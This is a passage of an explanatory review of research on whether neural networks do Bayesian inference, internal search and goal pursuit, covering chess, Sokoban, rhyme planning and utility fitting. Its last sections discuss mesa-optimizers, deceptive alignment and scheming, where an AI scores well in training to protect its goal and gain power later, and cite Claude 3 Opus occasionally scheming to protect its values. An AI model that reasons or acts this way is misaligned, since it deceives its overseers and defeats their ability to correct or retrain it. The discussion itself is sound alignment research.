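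A Bayesian's predictions sometimes follow a simple rule. Suppose an urn contains balls of two colors, and every proportion of red is equally likely at first. After n draws, r of them red, the posterior predictive probability that the next ball is red is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After three red balls in four draws, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. A Bayesian gets this number by averaging over infinitely many possible proportions, but a network that only counts the draws and computes the fraction will always give the same answer.

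The regression networks also behaved like Bayesians. Akyürek and colleagues added random noise to the outputs in their prompts. If the noise has variance σ² and the coefficients have variance τ², the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². This λ also fit the network best for all the values of σ² and τ² they tried. So if the noise has five times the variance of the coefficients, a Bayesian given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) will predict 3 at x = 3. This gives a fourth description of a calculation that could already be described as a gradient step, kernel smoothing or ridge regression.

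*Learning Source Structure* warns that good average performance isn't enough to show that a network is Bayesian. It cites Panwar and colleagues, who found that transformers stayed close to the Bayesian predictions on the kinds of functions they had trained on but not on other kinds.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models more directly, using *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti states that, under mild conditions, predictions for such data treat order as irrelevant if and only if they are the posterior predictive for some prior. This is another representation theorem, so a model that met its condition would make predictions that fit Bayesian inference, however it arrived at them. But if a model doesn't meet the condition,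 it can't be doing Bayesian inference of this kind.

The test uses a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. We ask a model for the probability that the next toss is heads, then have it generate that toss, add the toss to the prompt and ask again. Over many repetitions, the average second answer should equal the first, because the generated tosses contain no new information. In our coin example, the first answer is 0.64. The second is 0.67 if the generated toss is heads and 0.58 if it is tails, so the average is 0.64 × 0.67 + 0.36 × 0.58 = 0.64.

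Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 50 observed tosses and 25 made-up ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 made-up tosses, more models fell outside it. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

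The conclusion is justified for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but it is too strong for every Bayesian account. As Falck and colleagues note, a language model must also allow for a list of tosses turning into something else, such as a dialogue. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each toss, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. The failures on long runs of coin tosses are therefore weak evidence, and the failures on shorter runs of normally distributed numbers are better evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been further trained to follow instructions, which may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

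Passing the martingale test would not have shown that a model was learning, since a model that always answers 0.5 never drifts and would also pass. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank with more data as quickly as a Bayesian's would. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but at close to the Bayesian rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model.

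### Which prior?

Whether a network looks Bayesian can also depend on which prior we compare it with. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a limited number of tasks and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The *memorizing* predictor's prior covers only the tasks in the training data, while the *generalizing* predictor's prior covers every task that could have been included.

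Suppose the possible slopes of a line follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs have noise of variance 1. The training data included only two slopes, 1 and 2.5, and the prompt again contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The memorizing predictor assigns 87% probability to the slope 2.5, so its average slope is 2.3 and it predicts 6.9 for a query of 3. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression with λ = 1, which gives a slope of 10/6 and predicts 5 for the same query.

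Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers' behavior depends on the number of regression tasks in training. Those trained on fewer tasks than a certain threshold behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on more behaved like ridge regression and could handle new tasks. Their title calls the second kind of learning "non-Bayesian" because a perfect Bayesian who knew the training distribution would consider only the tasks in it. Wurgaft and colleagues call both predictors Bayesian, since each is correct for some prior. The two groups disagree only about which prior to use as the standard, not about what the networks did.

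Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. Training on more tasks moved the networks from memorizing toward generalizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks were at first closer to the generalizing predictor but became closer to the memorizing one as training continued, so their performance on new tasks got worse.

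To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The memorizing predictor does better on the training tasks, but it is more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks it has to store. Early in training, the preference for simplicity outweighs this advantage. As evidence accumulates, the memorizing predictor's better performance begins to outweigh its complexity. At any time, the network's predictions should be an average of the two predictors', weighted by how strongly training favors each at that point. With three adjustable parameters, this model almost perfectly matched the networks' predictions throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit it. It also predicted that the time before memorizing takes over should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

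Wurgaft and colleagues' account is probably the most successful as-if account of in-context learning, because it predicts how networks will behave under new training conditions. They did not need the networks' weights, and they present the account as *rational analysis*, which explains behavior as a good adaptation to a problem. A network could match the account without containing two separate predictors or a number that represents the balance between them.

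### Looking for the mechanism

Shai and colleagues reported finding Bayesian *belief states* in a transformer's activations. These are the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states of the process that generates the data. This is evidence that a network can encode something like the 0.84 in our coin example, but it isn't by itself evidence that the network uses it.

Mechanisms that match Bayesian predictions can be simple. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* examines sequences in which each symbol depends on an earlier one. Transformers learned to find the relevant earlier symbols and used *induction heads*, attention heads that attend to what followed the same symbol before, to estimate the probability of each continuation. This mechanism amounts to looking back and counting, but its estimate was effectively the best a Bayesian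 could make.

Researchers also test mechanisms by removing parts. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies networks that learn from labeled examples to decide which of two distributions a number came from. It compares the standard network with versions that have no information about the order of the examples, have parts of the attention mechanism fixed instead of trained, or receive shuffled labels. If the version without order information works as well as the standard one, the task doesn't require the network to process its examples as a sequence. Such comparisons can identify what a network needs to learn, but different algorithms may need the same parts. To tell two algorithms apart, researchers have to change an intermediate quantity that only one of them uses, such as the leftover outputs in the two-layer example.

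### What each result supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction by von Oswald and colleagues | Some weights make a transformer take gradient steps | Whether training finds them |
| Their trained single layer | The layer carries out a gradient step | What deeper networks with softmax do |
| Probes by Akyürek and colleagues | The network encodes quantities that regression methods use | Whether it uses them, and in which method |
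| Layer-by-layer comparison by Fu and colleagues | Predictions improve too fast for one ordinary gradient step per layer | Which faster method, if any, the network runs |
| Tests by Shen and colleagues and Deutch and colleagues | In-context learning in the language models tested was not equivalent to fine-tuning | Whether they run gradient descent on some smaller internal model |
| Arguments by Xie and Müller and their colleagues | A network that predicts well enough will approximate a posterior predictive | How it does so |
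| Martingale test by Falck and colleagues | The models tested were not exact Bayesians about exchangeable data | Whether they approximate a Bayesian with a broader prior |
| Two-predictor model by Wurgaft and colleagues | Small transformers behave like a mixture of two Bayesians | Whether anything inside corresponds to either one |

The structural claim is well supported only for the single linear layer, where researchers could compare the weights directly. It is reasonable to say that language models learn from examples in a prompt and sometimes do so roughly as a Bayesian would. Showing that they also contain a learning algorithm with its own error to minimize would require evidence from inside those models, not just results from toy networks.

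## Whether trained networks contain search and goals

A network performs explicit search when it scores several options against a stored objective. Researchers have looked for this mostly in networks that play games, where they know what a good search would find.

### Chess without a search procedure

A network can play chess very well without an external search procedure. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. During a game, the transformer rates every legal move, and a short program plays the highest-rated one.

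The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. The table shows its results in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero normally combine a neural network with a tree search. Their *policy networks*, which suggest moves, can also play without the search.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
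|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It can't have memorized most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

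The program around the transformer technically runs an explicit search, because it lists the legal moves, scores them and plays the best. But this search is only one move deep, and all the difficulty is in the scoring. The transformer might calculate the scores by following lines of play internally or by recognizing thousands of patterns, and we can't tell which from its results.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

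Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

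The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, which makes this easier to check. A probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The researchers then replaced the activity at one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing it at the square of the second move in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing it at the most influential unrelated square would have lowered that probability only to about 37%.

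They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in that head to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

This is strong evidence that the network encodes a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, so the result isn't evidence of search.

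Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Corrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network favor the other line. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, but so could one that assessed each line separately, because move probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others. Cruz also found faint traces of the player's fourth move, and concluded that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

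### Finding the right move and not playing it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's mistakes. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but its final choice was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was also present in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

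Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play. They tested this by adjusting the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network had chosen. A search that scored moves with this output would have found the correct move. In these positions, the network has some look-ahead and a way of scoring outcomes, but it doesn't choose the move it would score highest, so someone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted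 the wrong move.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained networks to play it by trial and error, without giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure. The networks run the same layers several times before each move. With up to ten extra rounds of computation before the first move, they solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. We would expect a planner to benefit from extra computation, but other kinds of calculation also benefit from it.

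Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits. Edits intended to make the player push a box the long way succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

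In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels. Their probe predicted the directions of box moves 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy. Edits to the plan changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any alternative move that didn't obviously ruin the level. The network often walked in circles at the start of a level, and its plan improved faster than usual while it did so. Giving it six extra rounds of computation removed about three quarters of these circles.

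The two groups disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network seems to form a route, detect that a wall blocks it and switch to a longer one. They compare the process to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish having a plan from choosing among several plans by predicted value. They looked for a value attached to each plan, did not find one and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. Their caution is sensible because the network could encode the values in a form that their probe couldn't read.

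A later study traced much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plan in 59 *path channels*, each of which is a grid with one number per square. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

1. The network marks the first steps of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
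2. Its weights extend each path by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. After the researchers made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on levels 10 squares wide.

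This comes closer to explicit search than anything found in the chess network. The Sokoban network generates alternatives and eliminates some of them, and the weights that extend paths encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model. But there is no evidence that stronger activity means a better predicted result. The network may instead keep whichever path formed first or has the fewest turns. It also doesn't need to use a stored objective such as "boxes on targets", because paths that grow from the targets will lead there anyway.

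### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models also prepare for later steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", appeared before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word.

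So the model encodes a word it hasn't reached yet and uses it to choose the words before it. It also represents two candidates at once, which is more than Jenner and colleagues showed for chess. But the experiment doesn't show that the model drafts a line for each candidate and scores the results. It might only activate words that rhyme and fit the topic, with the most strongly activated one guiding the line.

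### A maze network with several goals

A network could pursue a goal without search, so researchers have also looked for goals directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, but that often went to the upper right corner instead. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and by editing these channels they could partly redirect the network to squares of their choice.

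The channels meet the standard for information that a system uses. But the network held the cheese's location in several redundant places, and it also tended to go to the corner regardless of the cheese. Whether it went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. There may therefore be no single answer to what this network's goal is, even when we can look inside and change the parts involved.

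### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim much more in *Utility Engineering*, concluding that value systems have "emerged" in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their main evidence is a set of forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B".

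A model may answer differently when asked again, so the researchers fitted a utility with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

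Unlike Shah's utility functions, these utilities could have failed to fit the choices, because only 1,000 numbers must account for 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, and each outcome has to keep the same numbers in every pair. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

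All of this evidence supports an as-if claim. For the structural claim, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. As models got larger, the probes became nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This is good evidence that large models encode something closely related to how they will rank outcomes. To test whether a model also uses this information, we could raise the probed value of one outcome and check whether the model starts to prefer it in comparisons that were not used to train the probe.

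The probes might also be detecting how desirable each outcome sounds rather than the model's own values. A model that has learned how people usually talk about the outcomes will encode this, and could answer consistently on that basis. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. This fits their view that models acquire values from the data, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that models learn how desirable outcomes sound.

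### Changing the question

A model has to choose "A" or "B" and can't report that it has no preference, so its answers don't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Adding a small benefit to one option, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish them. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a reasonable way to remove a bias toward "A", but it makes a model that always answers "A" appear exactly indifferent between all outcomes.

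Some of the most striking results are several steps of inference away from any answer a model gave. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly, and they regard the fitted preference as more revealing. But such a disagreement could also mean that the model has no stable preference.

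*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, supports the second possibility. They tested whether measurements of language models' cultural values stay the same when the questions are presented differently, and found that the measurements were highly unstable. The finding that choices become more coherent with scale can still hold, because a model can be coherent within one format and give different answers in another. But the instability makes it harder to attribute the fitted numbers to a single set of values that the model applies in every situation.

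### Stated beliefs and actions

A system that pursues goals also needs beliefs that guide its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities that language models state could be those beliefs. They described patients to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability of a disease, and in a separate conversation had it diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

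If a model's stated probability of illness reflects all the information the model uses to make its decision, the decision should reveal nothing more about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 have the disease but only 12 of the 60 do, the decisions contain information that the stated 30% left out.

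All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. The failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by only about 5% or 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. A second test checked whether models move toward the appropriate actions as their stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Rewording the request for a probability changed Llama's answers substantially, but changed the other models' answers only about as much as repeating the same request did.

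Yamin and colleagues did not have to assume a particular utility function, but they did have to forbid utilities that depend on the patient's description, because otherwise Shah's construction would fit whatever a model did. They note that passing both tests shows only that a model is indistinguishable from an agent with the stated beliefs. Failing a test counts against the stated probability, but not against the model having some other belief internally. Unlike the chess network, which had information that its final move didn't reflect, these language models made decisions that reflected information they hadn't stated.

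### How far training carries over

How training generalizes is indirect evidence about whether a network has goals. Training that changes a goal many decisions depend on should change behavior even in situations unlike the training examples, whereas training that changes many separate habits should change behavior only in situations similar to those examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some training transferred widely. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores on it, but didn't improve their behavior in separate audits. Giving advice is quite different from acting, so the first result suggests that the two depend on something in common.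 That could be a goal, but it could also be knowledge of ethical arguments, or a general idea of how an assistant like Claude behaves.

Such transfer doesn't seem to be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is evidence against one central set of values that training can adjust once for every situation. It is weaker evidence against stored goals in general, because training might add a local habit that overrides a goal in familiar situations and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Similarly, no one noticed that the CoinRun agents were pursuing the right-hand end until someone moved the coin.

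## Alignment arguments and proposals that need internal goals or search

Researchers have found plans and goal-related information inside trained networks, but no clear case in which a network's internal activity scores several options against a stored goal. How much this matters for AI alignment depends on what each argument assumes. The five claims about world models have counterparts for goals:

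1. *Fit*: some utility function fits what the system does.
2. *Recoverable*: an outsider could work out from the whole policy what the system steers toward, and the answer would hold across many situations.
3. *Encoded*: someone could read the goal off the system's internal state.
4. *Used*: changing that internal information would change what the system pursues.
5. *Search*: the system generates options and scores them against the goal.

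A system may also lack a single goal, as the maze network does. Its goals may be spread across many parts that promote different behaviors, or may change with the context.

### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

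Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. If it produces a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". The objective of the network's search is the *mesa-objective*, which nobody specified. *Inner alignment* means getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective. *Outer alignment* means getting the training objective to match what the programmers want.

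For example, suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be "reach doors" or "reach red things", and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would navigate skillfully to the furniture.

The argument has three premises. The first is that training on hard, varied tasks will sometimes produce networks that search. The second is that the objective of that search needs to match the training objective only on the training data. The third is that such a network will competently pursue its own objective in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective.

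The definition requires the fifth claim, but an agent can be dangerous even if that claim is false of it. An agent that keeps heading for red things in new mazes is a problem whether it plans a route or follows some simpler rule. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a "coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search is enough to expect coherence, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The second claim is therefore enough for the danger, and search is one reason to expect that claim to be true.

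"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The paper notes that even a brick has a behavioral objective, though it may only be the objective of behaving like a brick. People who cite the paper as showing that any trained system has an inner goal overlook this distinction.

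### Does training favor search?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which varied tasks favor search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it acts, and divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation then receives

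(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training is supposed to select the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits that each situation receives. With 50 kinds, the best x is 25, and search supplies 25 of the 32.5 bits.

The result depends on dividing everything except search by N, which assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. But a good rule can apply everywhere. For example, the Sokoban network's weights for extending a path by one square work on any level. The model therefore gives a reason to expect training to favor something general, which might be search or a set of widely useful rules.

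A second argument is that search can store a complicated policy compactly. A program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of turns for one very long maze, so a training process that favors short programs might find the solver even if it only sees that maze. But search takes time, and a training process that penalizes slow computation would favor ready-made rules. Training also changes weights in small steps, so it may not reach a search procedure if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

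Hubinger and colleagues used chess as one example, suggesting that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. Networks have since reached grandmaster level without a built-in search, and researchers have found look-ahead inside one of them but no comparison of different lines of play. This is some evidence against the prediction, though the network could contain a search in a form that nobody has recognized.

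Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. People solving a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and may consider only a few dozen complete solutions. They are searching in Wentworth's broad sense, as is probably any system with general problem-solving ability, but they do hardly any explicit search, which is the narrower sense.

Language models complicate the question because they can reason in writing. Hubinger and colleagues expected that saving intermediate results would make search easier to learn. A model that writes out three plans, compares them and chooses one has carried out a search in its text, even if no layer of the network performs a search. The written search is much easier to inspect than one inside the network, provided the written comparison determines the choice.

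### Scheming

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) studies a narrower category, *schemers*, which are AIs that understand how they are being trained and try to score well in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. An AI that flatters users insincerely, just to get a higher score, is not a schemer.

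For an AI to be a schemer, four things have to be true:

1. It has a goal that extends beyond the *episode*, roughly the period over which training puts pressure on it to do well.
2. It knows that it is in training and how training works.
3. It concludes that scoring well will help it gain power, for example because training will then leave its goal alone.
4. It scores well in substantial part because of that conclusion.

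Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, trained by standard methods on varied long tasks, aware of its situation and coherently goal-directed. If only half of the models that meet the other conditions were goal-directed in this sense, and the rest could not scheme, the probability across all of them would be about 12%.

He has two main reasons for doubt. The third condition may fail, because training might keep changing a schemer's goal however well it scores, and then playing along would not protect the goal. A schemer also has to spend effort working out why it should cooperate and looking for chances to stop, and training may select against that effort.

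This argument needs the fourth claim. If an AI's good behavior consists of fixed habits, it isn't scheming, even if someone could decode a sinister goal from its activations. The argument doesn't need explicit search, because an AI could conclude "score well for now" once and then rely on that conclusion. The same harm could occur without an internal goal, since a lookup table that behaved well in training and seized power at the first good opportunity would be just as dangerous. But we would have no reason to expect training to produce those entries unless a goal connected the good behavior with the bad.

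In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed AI as having something like a slot for its goal and separate machinery for pursuing whatever is in the slot. In a messy one, goals aren't clearly separate from beliefs, skills and habits. He compares two equally capable workers on a factory farm, an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages and a man who loves the work. The advocate will probably be worse at the job however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. A messy schemer might likewise score lower than an AI that likes its tasks, and training would then tend to remove it.

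Carlsmith also imagines a skeptic who says only that a model is a policy that scores well in training, and refuses to predict what it will do elsewhere. He agrees that the scheming hypothesis goes much further, because it involves claims about what happens "inside the model's head". He replies that most arguments about alignment go that far too, but he doesn't claim that they are right to. He lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways the whole discussion could be misguided.

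An AI whose goals depend on context could still scheme. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give the example of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model. It rarely schemed, but when it did, it sought to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own long-run harmlessness in others. The model may have cared about both goals in every context, but an AI could in principle scheme for different ends in different situations. Such an AI would be less able to carry out a single plan across all situations.

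### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a *counting argument*. If training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins, an AI that scores well without scheming has to want coins, something closely tied to coins, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to collect coins for now. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

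Carlsmith doesn't fully endorse this strict version. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise favor some goals over others. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith is persuaded instead by a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them all.

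Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Practically all of those functions get most other sums wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add. Networks can fail in that way, since other researchers have deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

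Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favor one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, one of the 2019 paper's lead authors, answered that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Training selects weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a program is 100 bits long. A table of the training answers takes up 60 bits and the other 40 can be anything, so 2⁴⁰ programs contain the table, and they respond to new questions in many different ways. A general rule for addition takes up 20 bits and the other 80 do nothing, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. Programs that can add therefore outnumber the tables by about a trillion to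 one, even though they all compute the same function.

The corrected count therefore implies that networks will generalize, and the parody no longer works against it. Whether it also implies that schemers outnumber non-schemers depends on two quantities. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes g bits, which in a schemer can encode any goal, and that a schemer needs s bits of extra machinery to work out that it should behave as intended. There are then 2^(g − s) schemers for every non-schemer. If g is 30, schemers are about a million times more numerous than non-schemers when s is 10, and about a million times rarer when s is 50.

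Nobody knows g or s. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in effect that s is small, because an AI powerful enough to worry about will already be able to plan and deceive. Carlsmith suspects g is small, because both schemers and non-schemers will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, and will differ only in which concept guides their choices. He expects the disadvantage of the extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. The count also leaves out speed, which probably favors AIs that don't have to work out why they should cooperate.

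The parody therefore defeats the strict argument, and the repaired argument depends on unknown facts about which networks training tends to produce. Carlsmith responded similarly to Belrose and Pope. He thought that one failed prediction doesn't discredit a rough guess made in ignorance, but that direct evidence that training tends not to produce schemers would matter far more than the philosophy of counting. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to make agents mostly go for coins instead of one of the many stranger goals that also fit. This is a little evidence about what training tends to produce, though those agents were far too simple to scheme.

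All these counts treat the goal as something that can vary while the rest of the network stays the same. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism*. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate goal slot, because staying ready for goals one doesn't have takes a lot of resources. If a network's goal is spread across its habits, changing the goal changes the habits, and many of the supposed schemers would no longer score well. The counting argument therefore needs both the fourth claim and a fairly clean separation between the goal and the rest of the network. Without that separation, it isn't clear what we should be counting. People still use arguments of this form. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, from May 2026, gives the example that the goals compatible with our survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

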